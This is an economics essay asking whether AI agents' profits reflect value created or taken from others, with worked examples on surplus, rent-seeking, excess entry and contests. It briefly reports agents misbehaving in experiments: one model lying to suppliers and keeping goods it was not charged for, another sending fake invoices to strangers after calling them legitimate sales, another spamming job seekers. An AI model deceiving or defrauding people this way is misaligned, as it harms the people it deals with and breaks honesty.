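# Do AI agents' profits reflect value created or value taken from others?

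## What is the difference between creating value and capturing it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own towards a goal that someone gave it. It can buy inventory, set prices, write and sell software, or trade shares. Since 2025 several companies have put agents in charge of simulated and real businesses, often with little more instruction than to make money. The early results are mixed. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office whose AI shopkeeper lost money at first, partly because staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. The Decoder reported that the shop became profitable with newer models, and *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within about a year. A harder trial came in late 2026 with Andon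 Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents thought up their own businesses and ran them in the real world. All fifteen businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) puts their combined loss at $2,742 over that time, excluding the cost of computing.

When an agent earns money, its bank balance shows little about where that money came from. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored only on its final balance. Two OpenAI models are close together at the top, with GPT-6 Astra averaging $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428. Yet Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Astra never lied, while Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Sol made some of its money by stocking drinks that customers wanted and some at its suppliers' expense,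 but its final balance doesn't separate the two.

Economists have long distinguished creating value from capturing it, mostly with monopolists, lobbyists and thieves in mind. Their terms apply to software with little adjustment.

### Surplus, transfers and rent

An activity creates value if it raises total surplus, which is what everyone affected gains minus what they give up, measured in money. A transfer, such as a gift or theft of cash, gives one party exactly what another loses, so it doesn't change total surplus by itself. But carrying out the transfer nearly always uses some resources, which slightly lowers total surplus.

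Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. If a server's owner would keep it running for $20 a day and it brings in $30, the other $10 is rent. Earning rent is not disreputable in itself, and an inventor with a popular product earns it too.

Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture existing wealth, or a protected position, without producing anything new. In a common example, which the economist Robert Shiller has used, a landowner stretches a chain across a river and hires a collector to charge boats for lowering it. The boat owners get nothing they did not already have. The landowner gets the fees, but uses the chain and the collector's labor to obtain them.

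To sort an agent's income in these terms, one has to look at other people's accounts as well as the agent's own:

change in total surplus = the agent's profit + the change for customers + the change for rivals and suppliers + the change for third parties

Third parties are people who took no part in any deal with the agent. Each change is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had not acted. Most of the practical difficulty comes from this comparison, because nobody observes what would have happened. Any payment between two of these parties is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out, leaving only the benefits people receive and the resources someone used up.

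### Four agents that each earn $100

The table compares four agents with identical profits. The customer column also includes the person on the other side of a trade. A fraud victim counts as a third party because they never agreed to buy anything.

| Agent | What it does | Agent's profit | Customers | Rivals and suppliers | Third parties | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repairs software | +$100 | +$150 | $0 | $0 | +$250 |
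| B | Wins a client from an equally good rival | +$100 | $0 | −$100 | $0 | $0 |
| C | Trades just ahead of public news | +$100 | −$110 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| D | Sends a fake invoice | +$100 | $0 | $0 | −$125 | −$25 |

Agent A repairs software that nobody else was going to repair. The customer values the repair at $300 and pays $150, and A spends $50 on computing power and testing. A earns $100 and the customer gains $150, so total surplus rises by $250. The price only determines how they divide that gain. A would earn $10 at a price of $60 and $240 at a price of $290, but the total would still be $250.

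The calculation assumes that A's $50 cost is what the same computing power would have earned elsewhere, so that A's suppliers are no better off than before. If the suppliers would have accepted $40, then $10 of their income is rent, and the change in total surplus is $260. The same assumption applies to the other three agents' costs.

Agent B does the same sort of job, but a rival would have done it at the same price, cost and quality. The client is no better or worse off, B earns $100 more and the rival earns $100 less, so the total change is zero. Economists call this business stealing, though it is legal and ordinary. B's work was useful, and the client may value it as highly as A's customer valued the repair, but it would have been done anyway. The total is zero only if the rival has nothing better to do with the freed time. If the rival instead serves a paying customer who would otherwise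 have gone without, that customer's benefit and the rival's recovered profit count too, and the total becomes positive.

Agent C spends $10 to learn good news moments before it becomes public, and buys shares at the old price. When the price jumps, C gains $110 and the person who sold to it misses out on $110. C's profit is $100, and the total for both of them is −$10. If the seller would otherwise have sold to someone else in that same minute, the loss falls on that other buyer instead, and the total is still −$10. The price would have moved a moment later without C, so the early trade helped nobody else. Hirshleifer (1971) made the general point that superior information can bring its holder a private gain even when it has no social usefulness. This example is built to have no side benefits, and how much real trading resembles it is a long-running dispute.

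Agent D spends $5 producing a fake invoice and collects $105 from someone who pays it by mistake. The victim then spends $20 worth of time and fees unsuccessfully disputing the charge. D gains $100, the victim loses $125, and total surplus falls by $25.

A real agent has attempted what D does, though without D's success. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as it could. The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 model offered audits of public software projects. When email providers began to block its messages, it sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers who had ordered nothing. In its recorded reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided to call it a legitimate sales action. The researchers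 voided every invoice, and the agent earned nothing.

### Price effects and externalities

An agent also affects people it never deals with, but not all of these effects change total surplus. Suppose A's arrival in the market forces another repairer to cut the price for an existing customer from $200 to $150. The customer gains the $50 that the repairer loses, so the price cut transfers money between them without changing total surplus.

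An externality is an effect of a transaction on people outside it that the price does not include. Some externalities change total surplus because they use up or damage something, or provide something for free. If A's repair slows the computers of other firms on the same network, those firms lose working time that nobody else gains. If A publishes the repair and strangers use it to fix the same fault, they gain and nobody pays. Economists sometimes call price effects "pecuniary externalities", which makes them easy to confuse with these cases, but a competitor's margin lost through a price change is matched by a gain to someone else.

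Unwanted email is a small example. The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs tested sent 2,797 emails in total. One agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected job seekers' addresses from a public hiring thread and promoted a résumé service to them. One recipient complained of hearing from it about three times a day. If each of the agents' emails took ten seconds of someone's attention, and that time was worth $30 an hour, the recipients together lost about $230. The ten seconds and the $30 are guesses for illustration. The agents' accounts would omit this cost whatever its size, because no agent had to pay it.

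A price change leaves total value unchanged only if people keep buying the same things. Posner (1974) describes the standard case in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*. When a monopolist raises a price, the customers who keep buying lose exactly what the monopolist gains from them. Other customers switch to substitutes, and nobody gains what they lose. Economists call the loss to these customers deadweight loss.

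Suppose a product costs $100 to make, sells for $100 and has 100 buyers. A seller gains control of the market and raises the price to $120. Ninety buyers stay and pay $1,800 more in total, which is a transfer to the seller. The other ten stop buying. If the amounts they were willing to pay were spread evenly between $100 and $120, they lose an average of $10 each, for a deadweight loss of $100. An observer who saw only the seller's extra profit could easily mistake it for value created.

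### Why a zero-sum prize leaves a loss

C's $110 moves from one account to another, so the prize itself is zero-sum, as people often say of trading or fraud. But C also spent $10 on effort and equipment that could have gone into something useful, so the total is negative once that cost is included.

Agent D's fraud reduces total surplus by the same amount whether or not D keeps the money. If the victim's dispute succeeds and D has to return the $105, D has still lost the $5 it spent on the invoice, and the victim has lost the $20 spent on the dispute. Total surplus still falls by $25, because the refund changes who has the $105 but doesn't recover the time either side spent.

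For much of the twentieth century, economists treated a transfer as free to society as a whole. Gordon Tullock disputed this in a 1967 paper on tariffs, monopolies and theft, which described what the economist Anne Krueger later named "rent-seeking". *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) argues that wherever a transfer is likely, people will invest resources in getting it or in stopping it from going to somebody else. Tullock applied this to theft, war, bargaining, government redistribution and even charity. Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of thieves who smash a car window and take two wallets. The cash changes hands, but the window is destroyed and the owners lose time cancelling their cards.

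Posner used theft in the same way, to explain why it is wrong to count only the deadweight loss of monopoly. Theft does not restrict anyone's output, so by the conventional measure society would lose nothing. But society loses the labour that goes into stealing and guarding against thieves. If a burglar takes three radios and drops and breaks one on the way out, the broken radio corresponds to deadweight loss and is lost in addition to that labour. A stolen radio may also be worth less to the thief than to its owner, which is a further loss.

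Spending on defence matters more than the D example suggests, because people pay for locks, spam filters and invoice checks even on days when no fraud takes place. When many agents compete for one prize, the losers' costs count as well as the winner's.

### What the measure ignores

Total surplus is convenient because it is measured in the same unit as an agent's profit, but it counts a dollar equally no matter who holds it.

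Suppose, as economists often do, that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A dollar then matters ten times as much to a household living on $20,000 a year as to one living on $200,000. If C's owner is the poorer household and the seller of the shares is the richer one, C's trade raises welfare considerably even though it lowers total surplus by $10, because the owner's $100 gain matters more than the seller's $110 loss. If the seller is the poorer household instead, the trade does real harm. Total surplus falls by $10 in both cases, so it can't show when a transfer to the poor is well worth the loss.

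The usual defence goes back to Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed in the 1930s that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Later defenders added that taxes and benefits are the better tool for fairness, so other rules can aim to make the total as large as possible. That division of labour is reasonable where a government does redistribute, but it offers little to a person who loses money to an agent and gets none of it back.

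The measure also doesn't count wrongdoing as such. By this measure, D's fraud is only $15 worse than C's trade. If the victim had never noticed the false charge, and so had spent nothing on disputing it, the fraud would score −$5, better than the trade. Nobody has to accept that as a moral ranking, because total surplus measures only how much value there is to share.

What people will pay is also an imperfect measure of how much they benefit, because it depends on how much money they have and what they believe. If A had frightened the customer into thinking the fault was dangerous, A would have partly invented the $300 valuation, and with it much of the $250. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that this is a particular concern with AI, because a system that recommends and persuades can help create the wants it then satisfies. Ruan would ground value in people's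 lasting capability to flourish and treat price and profit only as partial signals of it.

Other theories base value on labour. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) builds a model on the strict assumption that only living human labour creates new value, while AI systems pass on existing value. Under that assumption, even A's repair creates no new value, even if the customer is glad to have it.

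## When does profit match the value created?

A seller's profit equals what it adds to total surplus when everyone else's gains and losses add up to zero. None of the four agents that earn $100 meets that condition. Agent A adds more than its profit because its customer gains too, while B, C and D add less than theirs because other people lose.

Gains and losses to others can also cancel by luck. If an agent's customer gained $50 and a rival lost $50, the agent's profit would equal the value it created. Economists have looked for conditions under which profit and value created would match without depending on luck.

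### Full appropriation

A party's marginal contribution is total surplus with that party present minus total surplus without it. In *Appropriation and Efficiency* (1995), Makowski and Ostroy call it "full appropriation" when a party's reward equals this contribution. Their earlier essay, *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism* (1992), explains how competition can bring this about. In a perfectly competitive market, every customer of a firm could get an equally good deal elsewhere, so customers would lose nothing if the firm vanished. The firm must therefore already be charging for everything it adds. Its costs measure what the same workers and materials would have produced in other uses, so its profit equals its marginal contribution.

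Sellers who compete with each other can still each earn a profit equal to the value they add. Suppose three repairers can each do one job at a cost of $50, and four customers would pay up to $300, $280, $260 and $240. The repairers serve the three customers willing to pay the most, at a price between $240 and $260. Below $240 the fourth customer would start bidding, and above $260 the third would drop out. If one repairer left, the $260 customer would go without and total surplus would fall by $210, which is what each repairer earns at a price of $260. The customer who would have paid $300 still gains $40, but that gain doesn't depend on any one repairer, because another would have taken the job.

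At a price of $240, each repairer earns $190, which is $20 less than the value they create. The gap comes from the $20 difference between the most the third customer would pay and the most the fourth would pay. With thousands of customers whose limits are pennies apart, the price can barely vary, and profit matches the value created to within pennies.

Agent A, by contrast, is the only repairer available and has only one customer, so if either stayed away, the whole $250 would disappear. Each therefore has a marginal contribution of $250. Together that makes $500, but there is only $250 to divide, so no price can give both their full contribution. MacDonald and Ryall's *How do value creation and competition determine whether a firm appropriates value?* derives a general condition for competition to guarantee a firm some share of the value it helps create. A has no such guarantee, so its share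 depends on bargaining.

Large suppliers have a similar problem. Makowski and Ostroy give the example of a worker who supplies a lot of labour, and a company running thousands of agents would be in much the same position. Suppose the company can supply three hours of work, and buyers value the first at $60, the second at $40 and the third at $20. If all hours sell at one price, it must charge $20 to sell all three, and it collects $60 for work worth $120. It would earn $80 by withholding the third hour and selling two at $40 each. Either way it earns less than its work is worth, and the more profitable choice also wastes an hour that a buyer wanted.

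An extreme case is a product that only one maker could produce, such as Edwin Land's Polaroid camera, which Makowski and Ostroy mention. If Land had charged only what each camera cost to make, his company would have earned no profit, however badly people would have missed the cameras.

The main attraction of full appropriation, where an agent collects all the value it adds, is that it gives the agent an incentive to choose the most valuable project. Suppose an agent can develop one of two tools. The first would add $500 to total surplus, of which the agent could collect $100. The second would add $200, of which it could collect $150. A profit-seeking agent builds the second, so total surplus is $300 lower than it could have been. If the agent could collect the full contribution of either tool, it would build the first. Economists have also designed schemes that pay each participant its marginal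 contribution, though these typically need outside money.

Full appropriation is not quite enough on its own. The 1995 paper adds a condition called noncomplementarity, which rules out failures to coordinate on which products to make. Suppose a marketplace for agents needs both an identity check and a payment system, and each is worthless without the other. Neither developer gains by going first, so both pieces may stay unbuilt even if together they would be very valuable.

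Makowski and Ostroy also list price effects on other people as an important potential source of market failure. A price change can distort what people decide to make even when it only moves money between sellers and buyers. The developer of the $500 tool, for example, collects just $100 because prices pass much of the rest on to others, so it chooses the wrong tool.

### When profit is too high

Agent B took a client from a rival who would have served the client equally well, which economists call business stealing. This costs more when each new seller must also pay to set up. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows that business stealing can then draw too many firms into a market.

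Suppose AI agents sell market reports. Setup costs $130, and each report costs $2 in computing. At $14 nobody buys, and every $1 off the price brings in ten more buyers. A single seller earns the most by charging $8. If a second seller enters, and each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, the price falls to $6.

| | One seller | Two sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $8 | $6 |
| Reports sold | 60 | 80 |
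| Total setup costs | $130 | $260 |
| First seller's profit | $230 | $30 |
| Second seller's profit | none | $30 |
| Customers' gain | $180 | $320 |
| Total surplus | $410 | $380 |

The second seller enters because it would make a $30 profit, but its entry lowers total surplus by $30. It sells 40 reports, 20 of which replace sales by the first seller. Buyers value the other 20 at an average of $5 above the computing cost, so they add $100 of surplus, which is less than the second seller's $130 setup cost. A third seller would make only $90 before setup costs, so it would stay out. Free entry therefore produces two sellers, although total surplus would be highest with one.

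Mankiw and Whinston prove the general version. For a small entrant,

change in total surplus = entrant's profit − (price − cost of one more unit) × sales that existing firms lose

They assume that as firms enter, total output rises, each firm sells less, and the price never falls below the cost of one more unit. Firms keep entering until the next one would make zero profit. If the price is still above the cost of one more unit at that point, the amount subtracted for other firms' lost sales is positive, so the last firms to enter have reduced total surplus.

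The excess can be large. With straight-line demand, constant unit costs and firms that compete by choosing quantities, as in the reports example, the two numbers of firms obey a simple rule (ignoring the need for whole firms):

(number that enter + 1)² = (best number + 1)³

Seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. This excess entry does less damage than it looks, because the extra competition also lowers prices. Mankiw and Whinston put the loss at 7.8% of the potential surplus in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

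The loss is much worse if newcomers don't cut prices. If both report sellers had kept charging $8, each would have sold 30 reports and earned $50, customers would have gained nothing, and total surplus would have fallen by the full $130 of extra setup costs. Setup costs for software agents can be very low, and Mankiw and Whinston find that the loss disappears as setup costs approach zero, provided prices also approach costs as more firms enter. If firms instead keep prices at the monopoly level, more and more of them enter until setup costs use up all the profit, and the loss approaches half the potential surplus.

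Markets tend to attract too many firms, but there are exceptions. Because firms come in whole numbers, a market can have one too few, and the loss can be large if that firm would have been the only one. A newcomer may also offer something different, so that customers who like variety gain more than they pay. Mankiw and Whinston show that this gain can outweigh the business stealing and leave too few firms. Entry can also bring rivals more business, and *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) confirms that too few firms enter such markets.

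Economists have tried to measure these effects in radio, where a new station may mostly divide an existing audience. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* uses advertising prices, station numbers and listening data from 135 US metropolitan areas to estimate how much additional listening and revenue a new station brings. The total value created is harder to calculate, because listeners pay nothing and station revenue therefore does not measure what they gain from more choice.

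Market power is harder to classify than business stealing. A firm that buys up its rivals and raises the price earns more while total surplus falls, because customers could have had the product anyway. But the inventor of a product nobody else could make may charge a monopoly price and still earn less than the value the product adds, since most buyers would have paid more. The inventor's profit would equal that value only if each buyer were charged the most they would pay. High margins alone therefore don't show whether profit overstates or understates the value a firm creates, because that depends on what customers would have had without the firm.

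Profit also overstates value when buyers make mistakes. Suppose an agent spends $10 producing a legal form and sells it for $60 to someone who expects it to hold up in court. It doesn't, and the form is worth only $20 to the buyer as a draft. The agent earns $50, the buyer loses $40, and total surplus rises by $10. If the agent also flooded a public website with requests while preparing the form, at a cost of $15 to the site's owner, total surplus would fall by $5, but the agent's profit would still be $50. Such mistakes are especially likely when buyers can't judge quality themselves, which is often why they hired an agent.

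### When profit is too low

The largest known gap between profit and value comes from innovation. When others copy an innovation, prices fall and buyers receive some of the gain. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators in US business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The paper infers this share from how much of the gain from rising productivity stayed in profits and how much reached buyers as lower prices.

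The figure is so low because innovators start with a small share and then lose most of it. Nordhaus estimated that they initially keep around 7% of the gain, and judged that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as others imitate or overtake them. Of every $100 of annual benefit, an innovator would collect $7 in the first year and about $2.30 five years later, while the public would keep benefiting. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

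The 2.2% is an average for a whole economy, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how much value one company created from its profit. Productivity also grows because of public research, better education and ideas that nobody owns, so some of the value in the calculation didn't come from the firms whose profits it includes. A firm's profit may also have come from something other than innovation. Agent D's invoices, for example, had no value, so multiplying its $100 by 45 would not measure value it created.

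A company's research can help other firms that learn from it and hurt firms that lose customers to it. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by using one measure of how close firms are in technology, based on the fields they patent in, and another of how close they are in product markets, based on the lines of business they sell in. A phone maker and a pacemaker manufacturer, for example, might both patent batteries without competing for customers. If the phone maker spends more on research, the pacemaker manufacturer may learn something useful, while a rival phone maker may lose sales and market value.

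Firms in the same field might also raise their research spending together because the field has become promising, which would look like one firm learning from another. To guard against this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for reasons unrelated to its promise. They found that the benefit to other firms' technology outweighed the business stealing, and that the gross social return to research was at least twice the private return. An earlier version of the paper (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2007) covered US firms from 1980 to 2001 and found spillovers in each of three high-tech sectors. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* and estimated that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about three to about four.

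These ratios aren't directly comparable to Nordhaus's 2.2%, though they look modest next to it. Bloom and colleagues estimated the return on a little more research spending, while Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of all technological progress innovators kept. Both found a social gain well above the private one, but neither estimate can be applied to a particular agent.

Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research had lower social returns, because those firms worked more in technological niches, where fewer others could use what they learned. An agent that fixes one client's unusual software may likewise produce little that others can use. But if an agent finds and publishes a fault in a widely used library, it could help thousands of firms without billing any of them.

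Profit always leaves out what buyers gain, so it misses part of the value created even when no new knowledge is produced. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models this with firms that choose between combining AI with a human team and using AI to replace part of the team. In the model, the surplus from each unit of demand, before labour costs, is the firm's margin plus the buyer's surplus, but the firm considers only its margin.

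Suppose a firm's human team earns it $40 before payroll and gives buyers $20 of surplus, while an automated version earns $25 before payroll and gives buyers $10. The human team costs $20 more in wages. If the firm automates, it earns $15 less before payroll but saves $20 in wages, so its profit rises by $5. Buyers lose $10. If the workers find other jobs at the same pay, total surplus falls by $5 even though profit rises by $5.

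Banerjee and Wang add that firms also ignore the effect of workers spending part of their wages at other local businesses. Their conclusion that keeping the teams can be best for the local economy relies on the strong assumptions that buyers gain at least as much from the human version and that payments to a distant AI company are lost to the local economy. If an automated service is better for buyers, perhaps because it is available at night, profit understates the case for automation instead.

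### Agents that make searching cheaper

AI agents may most clearly create far more value than they earn when they search and explain on a customer's behalf. Someone who wants a new tax preparer has to describe their finances again, and many people stay with their current preparer to avoid it. Suppose a different preparer would charge a customer the same price but be worth $40 more to them. Finding and briefing that preparer would take two hours of the customer's time, which they value at $30 an hour, so they don't switch. An AI assistant that already knows their finances could arrange the switch for $1 of computing. If it charges $3, its owner earns $2 and the customer gains $37. Assuming that the new preparer gains what the old one loses, total surplus rises by $39, and the owner's profit is about 5% of that increase.

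The gains could be larger if businesses had agents too. A caterer's online form can't capture every request, so someone has to follow up by phone. Two agents could settle the menu and price instead. Agents could also make very small purchases worthwhile, such as a single article instead of a subscription. Economists now study such markets, for example in Hadfield and Koh's (2025) chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

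The assistant's owner keeps so little because, like a repairer in a crowded market, it is easy to replace. If ten companies offer equally good assistants, the customer loses almost nothing when one of them shuts down. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore close to zero, and so is its profit. Together, the ten still contribute $39 every time someone switches, so a company's profit can accurately reflect its own contribution while greatly understating what the technology is worth.

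But not everything a customer saves is new value. If the new preparer does identical work at the same cost and charges $40 less, the saving comes out of preparers' margins. Total surplus then falls by the $1 spent on computing, even though the customer saves money. Over time, easier switching should push prices down for everyone, and people who previously couldn't afford a preparer would start using one. That would add value, but the first customer's saving doesn't measure how much.

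The most serious objection to this case is that competition between assistants may not last. A company with many users could restrict its assistant to businesses on its own platform, much as app stores control which programs reach a phone. It might have decent reasons, such as keeping out fraudulent sellers or compensating users when an agent makes a mistake. But it could also charge $30 for the switch that used to cost $3. The company would then earn $29 and the customer would gain $10, so total surplus would still rise by $39. The company's profit would be more than 14 times as large, even though the service had not improved. Customers who stood to gain only $25 would stop switching, and the $24 of surplus from each of those switches would be lost.

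The owner could also charge the businesses. Suppose a preparer pays $10 to have the assistant recommend it ahead of the best match, and the customer ends up with a preparer who is $25 better than the old one instead of $40 better. The owner earns $10 more and the customer loses $15. The $10 is a transfer from the preparer, so total surplus is $15 lower than with an honest recommendation.

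## What happens when many agents compete for the same prize?

Agent C, which traded just ahead of public news, could learn that news for $10 because no other agent was trying to learn it early. If nine other agents had wanted the same $110, all ten would have had a reason to spend more than $10 to learn the news first, and nine of them would have got nothing for their money.

### How economists came to count the contest

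In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger estimated that the deadweight loss from monopoly in the United States was 0.07% of national product. Most later estimates, for both monopolies and tariffs, were also well under 1%. Such small estimates were awkward for economists, who had condemned monopolies and tariffs for decades. *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock, 2008), a reprint of Tullock's 1967 article, cites the economist Robert Mundell's warning that such results would eventually lead someone to conclude that economics no longer mattered.

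Tullock suggested that monopolists had already spent their profits on obtaining and protecting the monopoly. Another explanation at the time was that firms without competitors grow careless and let their costs rise, but Tullock doubted that owners would give up money they could spend. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives the example of a firm in a competitive market that would earn $100 if its rivals left, and can drive them out for $99. The firm pays the $99 and its accounts show a profit of $1, so the monopoly would look almost harmless to anyone judging it by profit.

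Three journals rejected Tullock's article. Two rejected it as wrong, and George Stigler, writing for the third, said its ideas were already well known. A newer and more obscure journal published it, and Tullock knew of no response at the time. Anne Krueger worked out much the same theory in 1974, apparently without having seen his article.

In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Krueger studied licences that let firms import goods at the low world price and sell them at a high domestic one. Where officials gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build factories they didn't need. Where officials divided licences among all applicants, too many wholesalers set up, each too small to run efficiently. Where officials used their own judgement, firms paid for trips to the capital, hired officials' relatives and offered bribes. Krueger pointed out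 that bribes waste resources as well as transferring money, because they make government jobs more attractive, so people spend years on extra schooling, or stay unemployed, for a chance at one.

Krueger valued all such rents in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income. Import licences made up about 70% of that. For Turkey in 1968, Krueger had price data on about a tenth of imports. These goods cost 1,443 million lira including duties and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50% markup, Krueger put the licences' value at 1,404 million lira, which implied that rents on all imports were about 15% of national product.

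Both figures measure the value of the prizes, and firms may have spent less than that competing for them. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out that people often misreport the 7.3% as the amount of rent-seeking, when it is only an upper bound. (The post assigns the figure to Turkey.) Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, put the cost of rent-seeking at 30–45% of India's national product in 1980–81. They counted rents from controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as trade, but also assumed that the waste equals the full value of the rents.

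Posner likewise assumed that firms compete for a monopoly until nobody expects to profit, so together they spend everything it is worth. Applying this assumption to Harberger's figures raised the estimated cost of monopoly from at most 0.1% of national product to about 3.4%. Posner rejected the result because Harberger had identified monopolies by their high profits, and a firm that spends a monopoly's full value on getting it will report only an ordinary return. Price data avoid this problem. Studies suggested that regulation had raised US air fares by about 66%, and Posner used this to calculate a social cost of about 20% of airline revenue, two-thirds of it from competition for monopoly profits.

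### How much of the prize do rivals spend?

The standard model of a contest, also due to Tullock, gives each rival a chance of winning equal to its share of everyone's effort. Let the prize be worth V and each unit of effort cost c. A rival that exerts effort x, while the others together exert Y, has

expected profit = V × x / (x + Y) − c × x

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by Y / (x + Y)². The rival keeps adding effort until that increase, multiplied by V, is worth only c. If all n rivals are alike, Y equals (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

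effort of each rival = (n − 1)V / (n²c)

total spending = (n − 1)V / n

Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives these results and shows that no other outcome is stable. The cost of effort, c, appears in the first formula but not the second.

Suppose ten agents compete for an exclusive licence worth $100,000 by sending submissions to an official. Each submission costs $10. Each agent sends 900 and spends $9,000, so total spending is $90,000. If the cost falls to $1, each agent sends 9,000 submissions and still spends $9,000, but the official now receives 90,000 submissions instead of 9,000.

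Each agent earns $1,000 on average, but the winner gains $91,000 and the other nine lose $9,000 each. Someone who saw only the winner's account would see a very profitable agent. By this formula, ten copies of agent C competing for the same $110 would spend $99 in total, compared with the $10 that C spent alone.

### When one rival has cheaper effort

The result changes if only one rival gets the cheaper tool. Under Corchón's formula for unequal costs, when there are two rivals, each one's chance of winning is the other's unit cost divided by the sum of both unit costs. If one pays $1 per submission and the other pays $10, the one paying $1 has a 10 in 11 chance of winning.

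| | Both pay $10 | One pays $1, the other $10 | Both pay $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total submissions | 5,000 | 9,091 | 50,000 |
| Total spending | $50,000 | $16,529 | $50,000 |
| First rival's expected profit | $25,000 | $82,645 | $25,000 |
| Second rival's expected profit | $25,000 | $826 | $25,000 |

The first rival's profit rises from 25% of the prize to about 83%, while total spending falls from 50% to about 17%. The second rival sends far fewer submissions because each one now has little chance of changing the result, and the first doesn't need to spend much to stay ahead. Neither rival has made anything that people want. Of the first rival's extra $57,645, about $24,000 comes from the second rival's expected profit and about $33,000 from reduced spending on the contest.

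The advantage lasts only until the second rival buys the same tool. Both then earn what they did at the start but make ten times as many submissions. Each still has a strong reason to buy it, since a rival that keeps the old method is left with $826.

### What these results depend on

The cost of a unit of effort doesn't affect total spending here, because each unit costs the same as the one before. But people get tired, so the hundredth submission of the day costs a person more than the first. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) discusses a variant in which total spending is lower when costs rise faster than effort. If doubling effort quadruples its cost, ten rivals spend $45,000 on the $100,000 licence. An agent doesn't get tired, so its costs should rise roughly in line with its output. Replacing people with agents could therefore double the waste to $90,000, even though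 making each submission cheaper would not.

Spending also depends on how much luck decides the winner. In a pure lottery, effort doesn't improve the odds, so nobody spends anything. If the chance of winning depends on the square root of effort, ten rivals again spend $45,000. If the greatest effort always wins, even two equal rivals spend the prize's full value on average.

The number of rivals may also change. In Corchón's version with free entry, people join until the contest pays no better than productive work. If each can earn $1,000 elsewhere, ten enter. Together they spend $90,000 and give up $10,000 of other earnings, so the contest uses up the licence's full value, as Posner assumed. An agent's owner might give up only $10 by entering. A hundred would then enter, and the total loss would still be $100,000.

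Contests with several rounds can be less wasteful because a rival that falls behind may stop trying. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, find that this discouragement can keep rivals from using up the prize's full value in competing for it, even if the rounds could go on forever. But they also describe a contest over repeated incumbency in which a changeable environment keeps rivals trying, and their efforts use up almost all of the prize's value.

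The formula leaves out costs to anyone other than the rivals. If the official needs $1 worth of time to read each submission, reading 9,000 of them costs $9,000. Reading 90,000 costs $90,000, as much as the agents spend on sending them, which brings the total cost to society to $180,000 for a licence worth $100,000. Making submissions cheaper increases the waste in this case because the agents send more of them and don't pay for the reading.

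However, any part of the agents' spending that exceeds their suppliers' costs is a transfer to the suppliers. If an AI company charges $1 for computing that costs it 40 cents, then $54,000 of the agents' $90,000 is its margin, though the company may have spent heavily to be able to charge that much.

### Talent and computing power

Contests also draw people away from other work. William Baumol, in *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990), argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what they reward those people for doing. In imperial China, ambitious men spent years preparing for the examinations that led to public office, a route to wealth. Baumol also retold a Roman story in which an inventor showed the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass, hoping for a reward, and Tiberius had him killed for fear that gold would lose its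 value.

*The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) argues that the ablest people choose the fields where extra ability raises earnings the most. If they start companies, they improve technology and others benefit, but the economy loses those improvements if they go into rent-seeking instead. The paper found that countries with a larger share of students in engineering grew faster, while those with a larger share in law grew more slowly. This is weak evidence that rent-seeking slows growth, because a fast-growing economy may itself attract students to engineering, and much of what lawyers do is useful.

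Computing power can move between uses much faster than talent. A lawyer needs years to retrain as an engineer, but an operator can switch an agent from repairing software to submitting contest entries in minutes. For example, an hour of chip time spent on repairs might earn the operator $3.20 after costs and benefit customers by another $4, while the same hour spent on a contest would earn an expected $3.50. The operator would switch for the extra 30 cents, and if nobody else did the repairs, total surplus would fall by $7.20.

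The argument applies less well to AI agents in the long run. A gifted person who becomes a lobbyist can't also be an inventor, whereas a company can run copies of the same model in both jobs. Chips limit how many copies it can run, but manufacturers can make more chips. Contests would still take electricity, materials and factory capacity away from other uses, but market prices would reflect that loss, unlike the loss of inventions a talented person never makes.

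### Job applications after ChatGPT

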